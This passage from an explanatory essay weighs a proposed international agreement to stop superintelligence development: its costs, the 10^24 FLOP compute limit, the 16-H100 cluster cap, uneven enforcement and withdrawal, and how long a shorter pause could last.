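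### Cost, enforceability and useful work

Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably be catastrophic. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably judge the drawbacks too great.

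The limit of 10^24 FLOP is also lower than the compute used for many ordinary products. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The technical body could exempt work in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the research ban would still block general improvements that those fields could use. Restricting more efficient chips would raise the future electricity cost of every permitted use.

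Enforcement would be uneven, because the limit of 16 H100s is far below the smallest site that outsiders can reliably find. For small clusters, the coalition would depend heavily on each government's willingness to search its own territory using sales records and mandatory reporting. A country could also withdraw, though it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. But North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

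A shorter agreement might avoid the most intrusive measures. The run on 1,000 hidden H100s would still take 2.6 years after one year of 3-fold progress, or 1.3 years after one year of 6-fold progress. If governments wanted only a one-year pause and were confident that no hidden site was much larger, they could probably leave small experiments alone. They would still need a plan for the better methods labs had ready when the pause ended.
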